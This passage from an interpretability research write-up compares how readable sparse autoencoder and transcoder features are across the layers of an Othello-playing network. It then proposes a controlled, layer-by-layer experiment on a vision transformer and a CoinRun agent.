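| 1 | 28.2% | 61.1% | 16.7% | 75.7% |
| 2 | 20.7% | 63.8% | 10.4% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 15.4% | 63.5% | 4.9% | 48.7% |
| 4 | 10.2% | 59.1% | 4.1% | 57.6% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 43.3% | 1.8% | 70.8% |

With the strict threshold, both columns fall steadily with depth. With the looser one, the SAE's share rises until layer 2 and then falls, while the transcoder's falls until layer 3 and then recovers. Many of the looser matches in layer 5 need long, complicated rules that a person would struggle to understand, so the recovery there doesn't show that the features are easy to read. The last SAE has more near-perfect matches than the first (280 compared with 221), but out of nearly seven times as many features.

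Meanwhile, the board became easier to read. Linear probes that classified each square as empty, the player's or the opponent's were 79% accurate in layer 0, 98% in layer 4 and 97% in layer 5. The same network can therefore seem to become more or less readable with depth, depending on the test. The two results are compatible because the deeper layers can represent the board clearly and also use it to compute which moves are legal. That computation requires checking for lines of discs in several directions, which short rules describe poorly.

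Two features illustrate some of the four possible outcomes. One SAE feature in layer 2 was active until someone played on square 16, so the residual stream had kept a simple fact about past moves. A transcoder feature in layer 1 was active when the board held at least 28 discs and fewer than three moves were legal, which is a composed concept.

Zhang's interventions confirm that some of the features affect the output. Swapping the features for "the last move was on square 32" and "the last move was on square 18" raised the probability of a move that was legal only after a move on square 18 from 0.05% to 14.1%. In layer 4, setting nine features for an opponent's disc on one square to zero raised the probability of a move that would be legal without that disc from 0.02% to 7.4%, while removing an unrelated feature had no effect. But all six of Zhang's main experiments used positions from a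 single game.

Replacing a layer's activations with the sparse versions kept accuracy at 99.3% or higher. Zhang concludes that any features people can't interpret must come from the network itself, not from poor training of the SAE. That conclusion is too strong, because the training preserved the network's predictions rather than its activations, and many different sets of features could do that. The study also had no comparison with a random network. Even a more powerful method couldn't find good rules for 13% of transcoder features and 20% of SAE features, probably because the list of 700 properties lacked the right concepts.

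*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) also reports different results from different tests. In an eight-layer Othello network, probe accuracy for the board increased with depth. SAE features that seemed to detect stable discs, which can never change colour again, appeared mainly in layers 2 to 4. But these features varied between training runs, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that the features may detect something simpler. For example, a disc in a corner is always stable, so a feature for "corner occupied" would look like one for stability.

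### One experiment for every layer

No published study seems to have combined all these controls across every layer of one network. A suitable subject would be a twelve-layer vision transformer trained to classify photographs, together with a copy whose weights are random. The experiment would have five parts:

1. **Matched dictionaries.** Researchers train an SAE and a block-sparse featurizer on every layer of both networks, with several random starts. They do this once with the same number of features in each layer, and once with as many as each layer needs to preserve the same amount of information. Without the second version, a deep layer might look confusing only because its dictionary is too small.

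2. **Known concepts.** They generate images in which edges, curves, colours and textures vary independently. In each layer, they train probes for these concepts on the activations, the reconstruction and the remainder, with random labels as a control.

3. **Human prediction.** They choose features at random and show people images from across each feature's range of activation. People then predict where and how strongly the feature will respond in new images. Other participants see uninformative examples, which gives each layer its own baseline for choosing correctly without understanding.

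4. **Interventions within the normal range.** Researchers replace a feature's value with one recorded on another photograph and leave the remainder unchanged. They measure the effect on later layers as well as on the class scores. This avoids the extreme values that researchers used to steer some game-playing agents.

5. **Union or mixture.** For features that respond to two kinds of image, they repeat the intervention on each kind and compare which outputs change.

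If people's predictions beat the baseline by a similar amount in every layer, depth itself wouldn't be making concepts harder to read. If predictions got worse with depth for SAE features but not for blocks, the problem would be treating concepts as single directions. If they got worse for both, but interventions still had clear and specific effects, the deep layers would contain features that the network uses but people can't describe.

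Collecting the human responses is feasible. A hundred features per layer, across twelve layers, two networks and two kinds of dictionary, comes to 4,800. Five people per feature would give 24,000 responses, less than twice as many as Colin and colleagues collected for their 2026 study. The uninformative examples would add to this total.

Researchers could run the same experiment on a CoinRun agent, measuring changes in its actions and value estimates instead of class scores. Comparing agents trained on 100 and 100,000 levels would also test the diversity hypothesis. This test would rely on people's predictions, which are harder to bias than their ratings of whether a feature looks interpretable.
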